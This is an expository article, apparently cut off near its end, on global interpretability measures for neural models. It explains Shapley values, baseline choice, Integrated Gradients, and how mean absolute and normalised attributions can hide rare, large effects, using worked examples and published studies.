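# Global interpretability measures for neural models: mean absolute attribution, normalised attribution, activation frequency and rule coverage

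## What do global interpretability measures summarise?

Interpretability research tries to explain how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan application, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole set of inputs. Each global interpretability measure gives every component of a model a single number. A component may be an input feature, a unit inside the network, a connection between units, or a rule that someone has written to describe what the model does.

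Mean absolute attribution is the average size of a component's contribution to the output, and normalised attribution rescales these scores so that components can be compared. Activation frequency is how often an internal unit is active, and rule coverage is how often a rule's conditions hold. A reviewer usually wants to know whether the model relies on a component, but each measure only summarises a set of records and can be a poor guide to reliance.

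### Local attribution and the Shapley value

A local attribution is a signed number for how much a component contributed to one output on one input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the SHAP method, showed that many existing techniques share one form. They write the output as a sum:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i$$

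Here $\phi_0$ is the output with every component absent, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of component $i$. An attribution of +2 means the component raised the output by two. Lundberg and Lee call the requirement that $\phi_0$ and the attributions add up to the output *local accuracy*; others call it completeness or efficiency.

Most models cannot run with an input absent, so an explanation method has to replace it with a baseline, which is a reference value or a body of reference data. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) catalogues 26 explanation methods that all simulate the removal of features, in widely varying ways. Some set the feature to zero, some use a default such as a grey pixel or the feature's mean, and others average the model's output over values from the data.

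The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In a model the players are the components and the payoff is the output. Let $v(S)$ be the output when the components in the set $S$ keep their actual values and all the rest sit at the baseline. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

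where $N$ is the set of all $d$ components. The bracket is the change in the output when $i$ joins the components in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the components arrive in random order, exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. So the Shapley value is just the average change that a component makes on arrival, over all possible orders.

Two features have only two possible orders. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, the input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The calculation needs four model outputs.

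| Features present | Model evaluated at | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | (5, 0) | 125 |
| $x_2$ only | (0, 1) | 1 |
| both | (5, 1) | 216 |

If $x_1$ is added first, it contributes 125; if it is added second, it contributes 216 − 1 = 215. The average is 170. For $x_2$, the two contributions are 1 and 216 − 125 = 91, which average to 46, and 170 + 46 = 216, as local accuracy requires. Alone, $x_1$ produces 125 and $x_2$ produces 1. The remaining 90 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

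People often justify the method with a uniqueness theorem. For a given $v$, the Shapley value is the only division that adds up to the total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff, and is additive across games. But the theorem assumes a fixed $v$, and Sundararajan and Najmi point out that different authors choose $v$ differently and get very different attributions. Exact calculation also requires $2^d$ values of $v$ for $d$ features, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software mostly estimates Shapley values from samples.

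### What the baseline does

Sarpong and Commey give a minimal example in which the choice of baseline changes the attributions. The model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the input is (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), neither feature changes the output without the other, and each gets ½. If the baseline is instead (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so the whole change comes from the second and the attributions become 0 and 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both cases. They treat both answers as correct, each for its own comparison, which seems right, but it means that an attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

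Some kinds of data have a natural baseline, such as a black image for a vision model. Tabular data rarely does, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally shift the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi see some use in this freedom. If a lender wants to tell a rejected applicant what to change, it can set the baseline's age to the applicant's, so that age gets no attribution.

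A baseline can also be a dataset, used in one of two ways. The *interventional* version fills in the absent features with values from the data, whatever values the present features have. The *conditional* version uses only data that match the present features. The two agree when the features are independent of one another. Otherwise, the conditional version can credit a feature that the model does not use. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is $f = y^2$, which does not use a second feature $x$. The input is (5, 5), a rare point; elsewhere in the data $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2. Because $x = 5$ occurs only with $y = 5$, knowing $x$ is as informative here as knowing $y$, and each feature gets half of the 22.5 by which the output exceeds its average. In a linear model that they trained on medical records of diabetes patients, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output,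 but the conditional version still gave them non-zero attributions. A fixed baseline gave them zero.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method for models with gradients, that is, models for which one can compute how fast the output changes as a feature changes. Integrated Gradients moves along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

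$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline $x'$ is the starting point of the line, and the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. On the cubic example, integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. The original paper argued that only integrated gradients satisfies its axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports these counterexamples and then provides its own characterisations.

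The same procedure can be applied to a network's internal components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, scored components of five language models. The baseline for each prompt was a minimally altered version with a different correct answer. A component's score is the difference in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by a gradient averaged along the line from one to the other. They also scored the same examples with a second method, relevance patching, and the two sets of scores had a mean rank correlation of only 0.36. Such disagreement isn't unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5.

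### The attribution matrix and the firing matrix

A reviewer can run one of these methods on every input in a review sample, which is the set of inputs that the global measure will cover. Stacking the results gives the attribution matrix, with one row per input and one column per component. LMU's *Global SHAP*, a set of lecture slides from a university course on interpretable machine learning, shows one for a model that predicts bicycle rentals, with columns for features such as temperature, season and humidity. The humidity column has large negative entries on humid days and fairly small positive ones on dry days.

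The firing matrix has the same shape but holds only zeros and ones. For an internal unit, the entry is 1 where the unit's activation exceeds a stated threshold. For a rule such as "if income is low and debt is high, refuse", the entry is 1 where the input meets the rule's conditions. In a language model, each row may represent a token (a word or word fragment) instead of a whole input.

Li and Subramani in effect turn an attribution matrix into a firing matrix. On each of 1,000 examples per task, they mark the highest-scoring components (the top 10% in their main results). They then keep the components marked on at least half of the examples.

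Each measure summarises a column of either the attribution matrix or the firing matrix. Mean absolute attribution averages the absolute values in a column of the attribution matrix, and normalised attribution compares that kind of score with the scores of the other columns. Activation frequency and rule coverage are both the share of ones in a column of the firing matrix.

Shuffling the entries within a column does not change the column's summary, so the summary cannot show which inputs a component acted on, or whether two components acted on the same ones. The firing matrix also contains no information about effects on the model's output. An entry of 1 records that a unit was active or that a rule applied, but the output might have been the same without that unit or rule.

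### Sparse autoencoder latents

In work on language models, the columns of a firing matrix often come from a sparse autoencoder rather than from the model's own units, because a single unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's activations in a more readable form. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer vector with few non-zero entries, and its decoder rebuilds the original from that. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the entries in the long one (*Latent Terms*, 2026).

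Each entry of the long vector is a latent. The decoder holds one direction per latent, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes these directions as a learned dictionary for the activations. A latent usually counts as firing when its value is above zero, the threshold used in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite with synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* also counts a latent as dead if it never fires over the evaluation set, which means its column is all zeros.

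*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the latents' directions as candidate features and cautions against treating them as the one correct set. A firing matrix of latents therefore depends on the autoencoder as well as on the model under review.

### Ablation and three senses of reliance

Ablation is the direct way to test whether a component matters: remove it, or fix it at a baseline, and see what changes. Li and Subramani set the activations of the chosen components to zero and measure the drop in accuracy. Their conclusions hold when they use mean values instead of zero. They also ablate a random set of components of the same number and type, because losing any components may make a network worse.

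"The model relies on this component" can mean three different things, and much confusion about global measures comes from sliding between them.

*Functional reliance* means that the function's output varies with the component. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) define the opposite case. A feature can be discarded over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all other features get the same output. The model therefore relies on the feature if the set contains two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Whether a feature can be discarded depends on the set. In the earlier example, $f = x_1 x_2$, if the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), either feature can be discarded because the other determines the output. Over all four combinations of 0 and 1, neither can be discarded.

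*Output reliance* means that the output changes under ablation. Whether it changes depends on the baseline and on what counts as the output. For example, if a system computes a score and then a yes-or-no decision, an ablation can change the score without changing the decision.

*Loss reliance* means that the loss, the model's error against the correct answers, changes under ablation. Testing for it requires labelled data. Li and Subramani measure this kind of reliance by the drop in accuracy. Covert and colleagues make the same distinction between methods that explain a prediction and methods that explain a loss, and it also applies to global scores. The LMU slides note that an average of Shapley values uses only the model's predictions, while permutation importance measures how performance changes when one feature's values are shuffled among the inputs.

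If ablating a component changes the loss, it must also change some output. If it changes an output, the function varies with that component, at least when the set of inputs considered includes the ablated ones. The converses do not always hold. A function may vary with a component that stays at its baseline value on every input in the sample, in which case ablating it does nothing. Ablation may also change the outputs but not the loss, because it makes some predictions worse and others better by the same amount.

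### A running example

A made-up system illustrates these distinctions. It adds the contributions of three components, A, B and C, to get a score, and flags an input if the score exceeds 5. The review sample has 1,000 inputs. The baseline is zero, so an absent component contributes nothing.

| Component | Contribution | Number of inputs | Contribution on all other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 on one half, −0.5 on the other half | 500 and 500 | none left |
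| B | +3 | 100 | 0 |
| C | +10 | 10, none of them among B's 100 | 0 |

Because the score is a sum, adding a component changes it by the same amount regardless of the order in which components are added. The component's Shapley value and Integrated Gradients attribution therefore both equal its contribution. The attributions do depend on the baseline. If the baseline were the average contribution, B and C would get small negative attributions on every input where they contribute nothing. The attribution matrix has 1,000 rows and three columns, and the table describes it completely except for the order of the rows. In the firing matrix, a component fires on an input when its contribution is nonzero.

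The score is 9.5 or 10.5 on C's ten inputs, 2.5 or 3.5 on B's hundred, and 0.5 or −0.5 on the remaining 890. The system flags only C's ten inputs.

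## What does mean absolute attribution say about a feature?

Let $\phi_{ij}$ be the attribution of feature $j$ on input $i$, in a review sample of $n$ inputs. The feature's mean absolute attribution, or score for short, drops the signs and averages:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\phi_{ij}|$$

Mean absolute attribution measures how far a feature moves the output from its baseline value, on average. It does not capture the direction of the movement, or whether the average comes from many small contributions or a few large ones.

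Much of the measure's popularity comes from software defaults. The Python package SHAP, which implements the method of the same name, plots this average in its standard bar chart of global importance. The chart has at most ten bars by default, so when a model has many features, most don't get their own bar.

### Units

Mean absolute attribution has the same units as the output that the attributions explain, so for a model of house prices it is an amount of money. Arize's *Interpreting & Analyzing Feature Importance Values*, a help page from a model-monitoring vendor, warns that SHAP values are on the scale of the model's output, which differs between models.

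The output of a yes-or-no classifier has two natural scales, the probability $p$ of a yes and the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Many classifiers add up their evidence on the log-odds scale. An increase in log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, but an increase from 4 to 5 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

The choice between log-odds and probabilities can change the ranking of features as well as their scores. Take a made-up classifier whose log-odds start at 0. On half of the inputs, only feature U is present, and it adds 1. On the other half, V adds 2 and W adds 4. In log-odds, U scores 0.5 and V scores 1.0. In probabilities, U moves the output by 23 percentage points on its half of the inputs, which averages to 0.12 over the sample. V moves it by 38 points if it is added before W, but by less than 2 points if it is added after, because W has already raised the probability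 to 98%. V's Shapley value is the average of the two, about 20 points, so its score over the sample is 0.10, which ranks it below U.

Each ranking is correct for its own output, so a reviewer needs to know a ranking's scale as well as its baseline. Rescaling the scores to shares of a total does not change this.

### Signed and absolute averages

If the average kept the signs, positive and negative contributions would cancel. The alternative score would be

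$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_{ij}\right|$$

In the running example, component A's contributions of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel, so its signed mean is 0 while its mean absolute attribution is 0.5. B and C have no negative contributions, so both averages are 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The signed mean can never exceed the mean absolute attribution, and the gap between them measures how much cancelling took place.

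Some researchers use the signed average because positive and negative attributions cancel in it. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use attributions to shrink time-series data before they train a classifier that needs more computation. They train a fast classifier and compute attributions on part of the training set. They then rank the channels (the separate signals that make up each recording) by absolute average and by signed average, cut each ranking where the scores level off, and keep the channels that remain in both. The absolute average picks out active channels, and the signed average is meant to demote channels whose role keeps switching between positive and negative, which they regard as uncertain.

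On artificial data with 20 informative and 20 useless channels, their best version kept 19 informative channels and no useless ones. It used an average of the typical series for each class as its baseline. With a series of zeros as the baseline instead, the same procedure kept only 4 informative channels, so the choice of baseline affects global scores too. Their main experiments always combine the two averages, which makes it hard to tell how much the signed average contributes.

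An attribution that changes sign between inputs may not indicate uncertainty. In a linear model with weight $w_j$ and the average input as the baseline, the attribution is $w_j(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)$. This averages to zero over the sample for every feature, however large its weight, so the signed average would assign no importance even to features that determine the output. The signed average can be informative only with a different baseline, or when the explained output differs between inputs, as it does when each explanation is for the class the model predicted.

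The absolute average has its own blind spot, which is direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove that a feature can have the highest score in a model and still have no overall direction. Their model squares the first feature and uses the second as it is:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a\bigl(x_1^2 - \mathbb{E}[x_1^2]\bigr) + c\,x_2$$

The two features are independent, both average zero, and the first is symmetric around zero. Let $a = 3$ and $c = 1$. Let $x_1$ be 0 half of the time and $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$ a quarter of the time each, and let $x_2$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then $x_1^2$ is 0 or 2 and averages 1, so the first feature's attribution is always +3 or −3. The second feature's is +1 or −1, so the scores are 3 and 1. But a straight-line fit to the model's output gives the first feature a slope of zero, because the output is the same at $+\sqrt{2}$ and $-\sqrt{2}$,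 and gives the second a slope of 1.

The sentence "income matters most, and higher income lowers the risk" makes two claims, and mean absolute attribution supports only the first. Kim and colleagues propose adding a second column beside the score for the coefficient from a linear fit to the model's outputs. They also include a measure of how closely the fit reproduces those outputs, because the coefficient means little when the fit is poor.

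### Frequency times size

Suppose that feature $j$ has a non-zero attribution on $k$ of the $n$ inputs. The other inputs add nothing to the sum, so

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\phi_{ij}\neq 0}|\phi_{ij}| = \underbrace{\frac{k}{n}}_{\text{frequency}} \times \underbrace{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i:\,\phi_{ij}\neq 0}|\phi_{ij}|}_{\text{average size when non-zero}}$$

The score is how often a feature contributes multiplied by how much it contributes when it does. For the running example, which has a baseline of zero, the factors are as follows.

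| Component | Frequency of non-zero attribution | Average size when non-zero | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |

Mean absolute attribution ranks the features A, B, C, the reverse of their order by size of effect. C comes last although it causes every flag the system raises. Removing A from all 1,000 inputs would not add or remove any flags. C's effect is twenty times as large as A's, so C would have to act on 50 of the 1,000 inputs to match A's mean absolute attribution.

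The ranking correctly orders the components by how much movement in the score each accounts for, with totals of 500 for A, 300 for B and 100 for C. It can mislead when someone uses it to answer a different question, such as which component could cause a flag.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which presents a fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, objects to summaries that conflate the magnitude of an effect with its prevalence. It recommends plots that show both, so that rare, large effects stay visible. The SHAP documentation notes that the default feature order favours broad average impact over rare, high-magnitude impact. It suggests sorting by the largest absolute value to find features that matter a lot for individual people, and the page on SHAP's *heatmap plot* demonstrates this option. In the running example, sorting this way would put C first with 10, then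 B with 3 and A with 0.5.

The split into frequency and size also depends on the baseline. Suppose that absent components contribute their sample average instead of zero. B's average contribution is 0.3, so its attribution becomes 2.7 on its hundred inputs and −0.3 on the other 900. Its mean absolute attribution rises from 0.3 to 0.54. A's average contribution was already zero, so A stays at 0.5 and drops to second place. In general, a component that adds $s$ on a fraction $p$ of the inputs, and nothing elsewhere, scores $ps$ with a baseline of zero and $2p(1-p)s$ with a baseline at the average, which is nearly double when the component is rare. C rises from 0.1 to 0.198 and stays last.

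When the baseline is the average, all three components have a non-zero attribution on every input. The frequency factor is then 1 for each of them and no longer separates rare components from common ones. A reviewer who still wants the split has to choose a threshold below which an attribution counts as zero, and should report that threshold with the result.

### Other summaries of the same attributions

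In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) examined the default ranking using two models trained on public data. The first uses the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The second uses NHANES, a health survey that followed people over time, to predict their risk of death. Age is the most important feature in both models by mean absolute SHAP value. The researchers then ranked the features by three other statistics.

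The *range* is a feature's largest signed attribution minus its smallest. A large range means that the feature has a strong effect on at least one input, so the range helps in finding outliers and bugs. In the Adult model, capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people have unusually high capital losses. A developer who saw only the default ranking might never have checked whether those records were errors.

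A single extreme input can inflate the range, so the *typical range* covers only the 5th to the 95th percentile of the attributions. A large typical range suggests that a feature has a strong effect for a sizeable group of inputs. In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white cell count also ranks high by typical range. Okeson and colleagues infer that the white cell count matters for more people in the data, while a few outliers may explain the range of the red cell count.

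The *frequency in the top three* is the fraction of inputs on which the feature has one of the three largest absolute attributions. It uses only the rank of each attribution within an input, so a few huge values can't dominate. In the Adult model, capital gain is third by mean absolute attribution, at 0.73, but is in the top three for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week has a much lower mean, 0.43, but is in the top three for 34%.

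The same statistics conflict even more for the running example. With only three components, every component is always in the top three, so the last row counts how often each has the largest attribution.

| Statistic | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| Absolute value of the signed mean | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | B, C, A |
| Range | 1 | 3 | 10 | C, B, A |
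| Typical range (5th to 95th percentile) | 1 | 3 | 0 | B, A, C |
| Frequency of the largest attribution | 89% | 10% | 1% | A, B, C |

The typical range is zero for C because C acts on only 1% of the inputs and the statistic discards the top 5%. The typical range is therefore a bad choice for finding rare behaviour. C ranks first by range, but its range would be 10 whether it acted on one input or on 500. The range also tends to grow with the sample, since extra inputs can widen it but never narrow it. For a component like C, reporting the frequency and the average size separately is probably more useful than any single row of the table.

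### What developers did with the rankings

In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten machine-learning developers from fields such as medicine, finance and retail, nine of whom had worked with SHAP. The interviews were about interpretability tools in general, but all ten developers used the default global ranking somewhere in their work. They used it to get an overall sense of a model, check that the top features matched their expectations, choose features for closer study, and explain the model to others. Several already knew its weaknesses, and some pointed out that it fails to account for fairly rare features that have a large influence when present.

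Seven of the ten agreed to a second interview of about an hour. Three worked with the NHANES model and four with the Adult model. Each participant first saw a notebook with the default ranking and then a second that added the three alternatives. Both notebooks contained detailed plots of every feature's attributions. After each notebook, the interviewer asked what the model had learned, how the participant would explain that to a non-developer, and what they would do next to debug the model.

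Most participants described the model in terms of a few top features when using the first notebook, but became less sure with the second. One said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Three participants looked for features that ranked high on every list and trusted those more. Five looked for disagreements between the lists to investigate. One of these five traced capital gain's high place in the default ranking to outliers. Another started from how often features ranked in the top three and found a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and suggests missing or mistyped values.

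The detailed plots in the first notebook already contained most of this information, but they barely reduced the participants' confidence. The new rankings apparently helped because they made the disagreement easy to see.

The participants worried most about time. One said that people in industry are often short of it and could easily skip the extra rankings under pressure. Okeson and colleagues think training and practice might reduce the time needed, since all the participants were seeing the alternatives for the first time.

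Seven people are too few to estimate how common any of these reactions is. All of them were experienced users, and they saw only two models, neither with a very large number of features. The researchers deliberately showed everyone the default ranking first, so some of the change could come from having a second look. The notebooks listed possible uses for each statistic, and participants mostly followed that guidance. The study recorded how confident people felt but didn't score whether their account of the model had become more accurate. Lower confidence was probably an improvement, given what the default ranking had left out, but the interviews can't establish that.

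### Current use

Five years later, the default is still in routine use. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) uses it to study which properties of tiny fat particles used in drug delivery send them to organs other than the liver. The study trains three kinds of model, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the held-out test data, and combines the scores into one consensus ranking. Ranking is sensible when the scores come from different models, because the models' outputs may be on different scales. Arize's monitoring product also shows this average by default, computed over all predictions in a chosen period.

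Other researchers now report additional measures alongside mean absolute attribution. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The data consist of pairs of answers, each labelled with the one a person preferred. For each pair, they estimated how reliably a reward model picks the preferred answer if the pair was in its training data. They then trained a small network to predict this estimate from features of the pair and the user, and computed SHAP values for the network.

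They call mean absolute attribution inappropriate for features that are rarely active. They also report how often each feature is active and its rank on only the pairs where it is active, where rank 1 means the largest absolute attribution on that pair. Three features from PRISM, one of their two datasets, illustrate the difference.

| Feature | Pairs where it is active | Mean absolute SHAP value | Harmonic mean rank when active |
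|---|---|---|---|
| A moderation filter flagged one of the answers | 0.57% | 0.00 | 2.83 |
| One answer complies fully and the other does not | 35.24% | 0.07 | 2.96 |
| The user is a native English speaker | 59.22% | 0.02 | 63.69 |

The moderation flag is a real example of a component like C. It looks irrelevant by mean absolute attribution, ranking below the user's native language, but when it is active, it ranks about as high as full compliance.

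High placings dominate the harmonic mean. A feature that ranks first on one pair and hundredth on another has a harmonic mean rank of about 2. The moderation flag's 2.83 therefore shows that it is sometimes at or near the top, but not that it usually is. The attributions also describe the reward models only indirectly, through the small network, which accounts for a little over half of the variation in the figure it predicts ($R^2 = 0.56$).

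The other dataset, COMMUNITY, shows how adding up the scores of related features can overstate their joint effect. Its columns for female and male users each have a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05. Nearly every user belongs to exactly one of the two groups, and in both columns the attribution is lower for members than for non-members. The two attributions therefore have opposite signs on almost every pair, and their joint effect is much smaller than the sum of the two scores, 0.10. To account for this, Verhoeven and colleagues add up the attributions within a group of features before taking the absolute value. By this method, all the columns about the user together score 0.28, whereas their separate scores add up to about 0.75.

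## What changes when attributions are normalised?

A mean absolute attribution of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the model's output. Normalising removes the scale and usually gives a percentage, which is easier to read. But "normalising" can refer to several calculations, which can give very different percentages for the same model.

### Three calculations with one name

As before, $\phi_{ij}$ is the attribution of component $j$ on input $i$, and $I_j$ is the component's mean absolute attribution over $n$ inputs. The simplest calculation divides each score by the sum of all the scores, so that the results add up to 1:

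$$P_j = \frac{I_j}{\sum_k I_k}$$

Another divides by the largest score, so that the top component always gets 1:

$$R_j = \frac{I_j}{\max_k I_k}$$

It is also possible to normalise before averaging. This calculation turns the attributions on each input into shares of that input's total, and then averages the shares:

$$W_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\phi_{ij}|}{\sum_k |\phi_{ik}|}$$

In the running example, A contributes +0.5 or −0.5 on all 1,000 inputs, B contributes +3 on 100 of them, and C contributes +10 on ten others.

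| Calculation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Divided by the sum | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Divided by the largest | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Normalised within each input, then averaged | 90.5% | 8.6% | 0.95% |

Dividing by the sum or by the largest score rescales every component's score by the same factor, so A's score stays at five-thirds of B's. Normalising within each input raises A's score to more than ten times B's, because A is the only contributor on 890 inputs and gets 100% of the attribution on each. On B's inputs, A gets 14.3% and B gets 85.7%, and on C's inputs, A gets 4.8% and C gets 95.2%.

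### Equal votes

The difference comes from how much each input counts. Let $T_i$ be the total size of all attributions on input $i$, and let $s_{ij}$ be component $j$'s share of that total. Then

$$P_j = \frac{\sum_i T_i\, s_{ij}}{\sum_i T_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ij}$$

Dividing by the sum and normalising within each input both average the same shares. Dividing by the sum weights each input by its total, so one of C's inputs, with a total of 10.5, counts 21 times as much as one of the 890 ordinary inputs, with a total of 0.5. Normalising within each input gives every input the same weight, however small its total.

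When every input counts equally, a component that acts on 1% of the inputs can't score more than 1%. If C added 1,000 instead of 10, its score would rise only from 0.95% to just under 1%. Normalising can also change the ranking. If B added 30 instead of 3, its mean absolute attribution would be six times A's, but normalising within each input would still give A a score of 89% and B less than 10%.

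Very small contributions cause the opposite problem. If A contributed only ±0.001, it would still get about 89%, because nothing else contributes on the 890 inputs. If it contributed nothing, those inputs would have a total of zero and no defined shares. Dropping them would give B 90.9% and C 9.1%, while counting their shares as zeros would give 10% and 1%. With estimated attributions, an input whose true total is close to zero gets the same weight as any other, even though its shares mostly reflect estimation error.

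There is still a case for weighting inputs equally. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) point out that the size of an attribution depends on how many features share the explanation and on the value of the prediction. A feature's relative importance within an input may therefore be more informative than the absolute size of its attribution. Equal weighting also suits questions such as what matters for the typical applicant. The top-three count that Okeson and colleagues tested also weights inputs equally.

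### Comparing models, classes and layers

Suppose retraining halves A's contribution and leaves B's and C's unchanged. The sum of the scores falls from 0.9 to 0.65, so B's share rises from 33.3% to 46.2%. B still adds 3 on the same 100 inputs, and the system still flags the same ten inputs. A reviewer who tracked only the shares might report that the new model relies more on B. Dividing by the largest score has the same problem, since B goes from 0.6 to 1. Normalising within each input almost hides the change, because A's share falls only from 90.5% to 89.8%.

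Shares can also stay the same when the model changes a great deal. If retraining divided every contribution by ten, no input would score above 1.05 and the system would flag nothing. All three calculations would give the same results as before. Only the raw total, which would drop from 0.9 to 0.09, would show the change.

The number of features also affects how to interpret a normalised share. Bhatt, Ravikumar and Moura (2019) note in *Towards Aggregating Weighted Feature Attributions* that an even spread over $d$ features gives each a share of $1/d$. A share of 5% is therefore half the even share in a model with ten features and five times the even share in a model with a hundred. Multiplying each share by $d$ corrects for this, but then adding useless features to the model makes every useful one look more important.

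Shares within a class don't show how much attribution the class has in total. In the running example, C gets 95.2% on the flagged inputs and A gets 4.8%. On the unflagged inputs, A gets 62.3% and B gets 37.7%. The breakdown by class is useful because it ranks C first on the flagged inputs, where C matters. But the average total is 10.5 on flagged inputs and 0.8 on unflagged ones, so a percentage point on flagged inputs represents about thirteen times as much attribution as one on unflagged inputs.

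For internal units, an analyst can normalise within each layer or over the whole network. Normalising within a layer gives the top unit a large share even if the layer hardly affects the output. If the analyst normalises over the whole network, the total may count the same effect repeatedly, because successive layers pass on the same information. *LAYA* (2025), which proposes a network that weights its own layers, rescales Integrated Gradients scores for the layers to sum to one so that it can compare them with methods whose layer weights already sum to one. That seems reasonable for comparing how different methods divide the credit for one prediction.

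### Splitting and merging features

A feature's share of total attribution depends on what counts as one feature. Suppose the software splits feature A, with attributions of ±0.5, into two identical features with attributions of ±0.25. Together they still have 55.6% of the total, but each has only 27.8%, so B now ranks first with its unchanged 33.3%.

If the parts have opposite signs, the other components' shares change too. Suppose A is the sum of one part that contributes ±1.5 and another that contributes 1 in the opposite direction. The model's outputs are unchanged, but the two parts have a combined score of 2.5, and B's share falls from 33.3% to 10.3%. Merging such features lowers the total again, as it did when Verhoeven and colleagues summed the attributions of all the columns about the user.

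This problem is serious for models that combine media, because one medium may have many more features than another. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, studied six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame and each word as a feature and computed Shapley values for the score of the correct answer. For each question, they then computed the shares of the video, the question text and the answer options, and averaged these over the dataset. (They first divided all the values for a question by the largest one, but this cancels out of the shares.)

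When attributions are summed, a medium with many features can be over-represented because many small values add up. A per-feature share therefore uses each medium's average attribution instead of its total. For FrozenBiLM, an early model that saw ten frames per video, the video's share on a set of first-person videos was 9% by total and 31% per feature. For VideoLLaMA3, a newer model that saw up to 180 frames, the video's share was high by total, especially for videos about an hour long, but low per feature.

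The per-feature share also has a weakness, because it can't distinguish a weaker component from one that the software has split in two. In the running example, splitting A into two identical halves changes the per-feature shares to 38.5% for A, 46.2% for B and 15.4% for C, the same shares as halving A's contribution. Similarly, sampling more frames from the same clip could lower the video's per-feature share even if the video affected the answer as much as before.

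A better solution is to measure the whole group directly. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) does this for models that take an image and text. It masks all the image tokens, then all the text tokens, then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the model's output falls each time. If these drops are $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$, the image's Shapley value is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[D_I + (D_{IT} - D_T)\bigr]$$

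The method then rescales the image token scores so that the ratio of image to text attribution matches the ratio of the two Shapley values. The ranking of tokens within each medium does not change, and the balance between image and text no longer depends on adding up token scores.

### Three schemes from 2019

Three papers from 2019 proposed improvements to simple averages of local explanations. All three used LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model to the network's behaviour around the input. The linear model's weights serve as the attributions.

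Van der Linden and colleagues started from LIME's global score, which they give as the square root of a feature's summed absolute attributions. The square root preserves order, so this score ranks features the same way as mean absolute attribution. They expected it to favour common words such as "the", which collect many small attributions. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) later made the same objection and added that much of what such words collect is noise. Taking absolute values makes the noise worse, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel.

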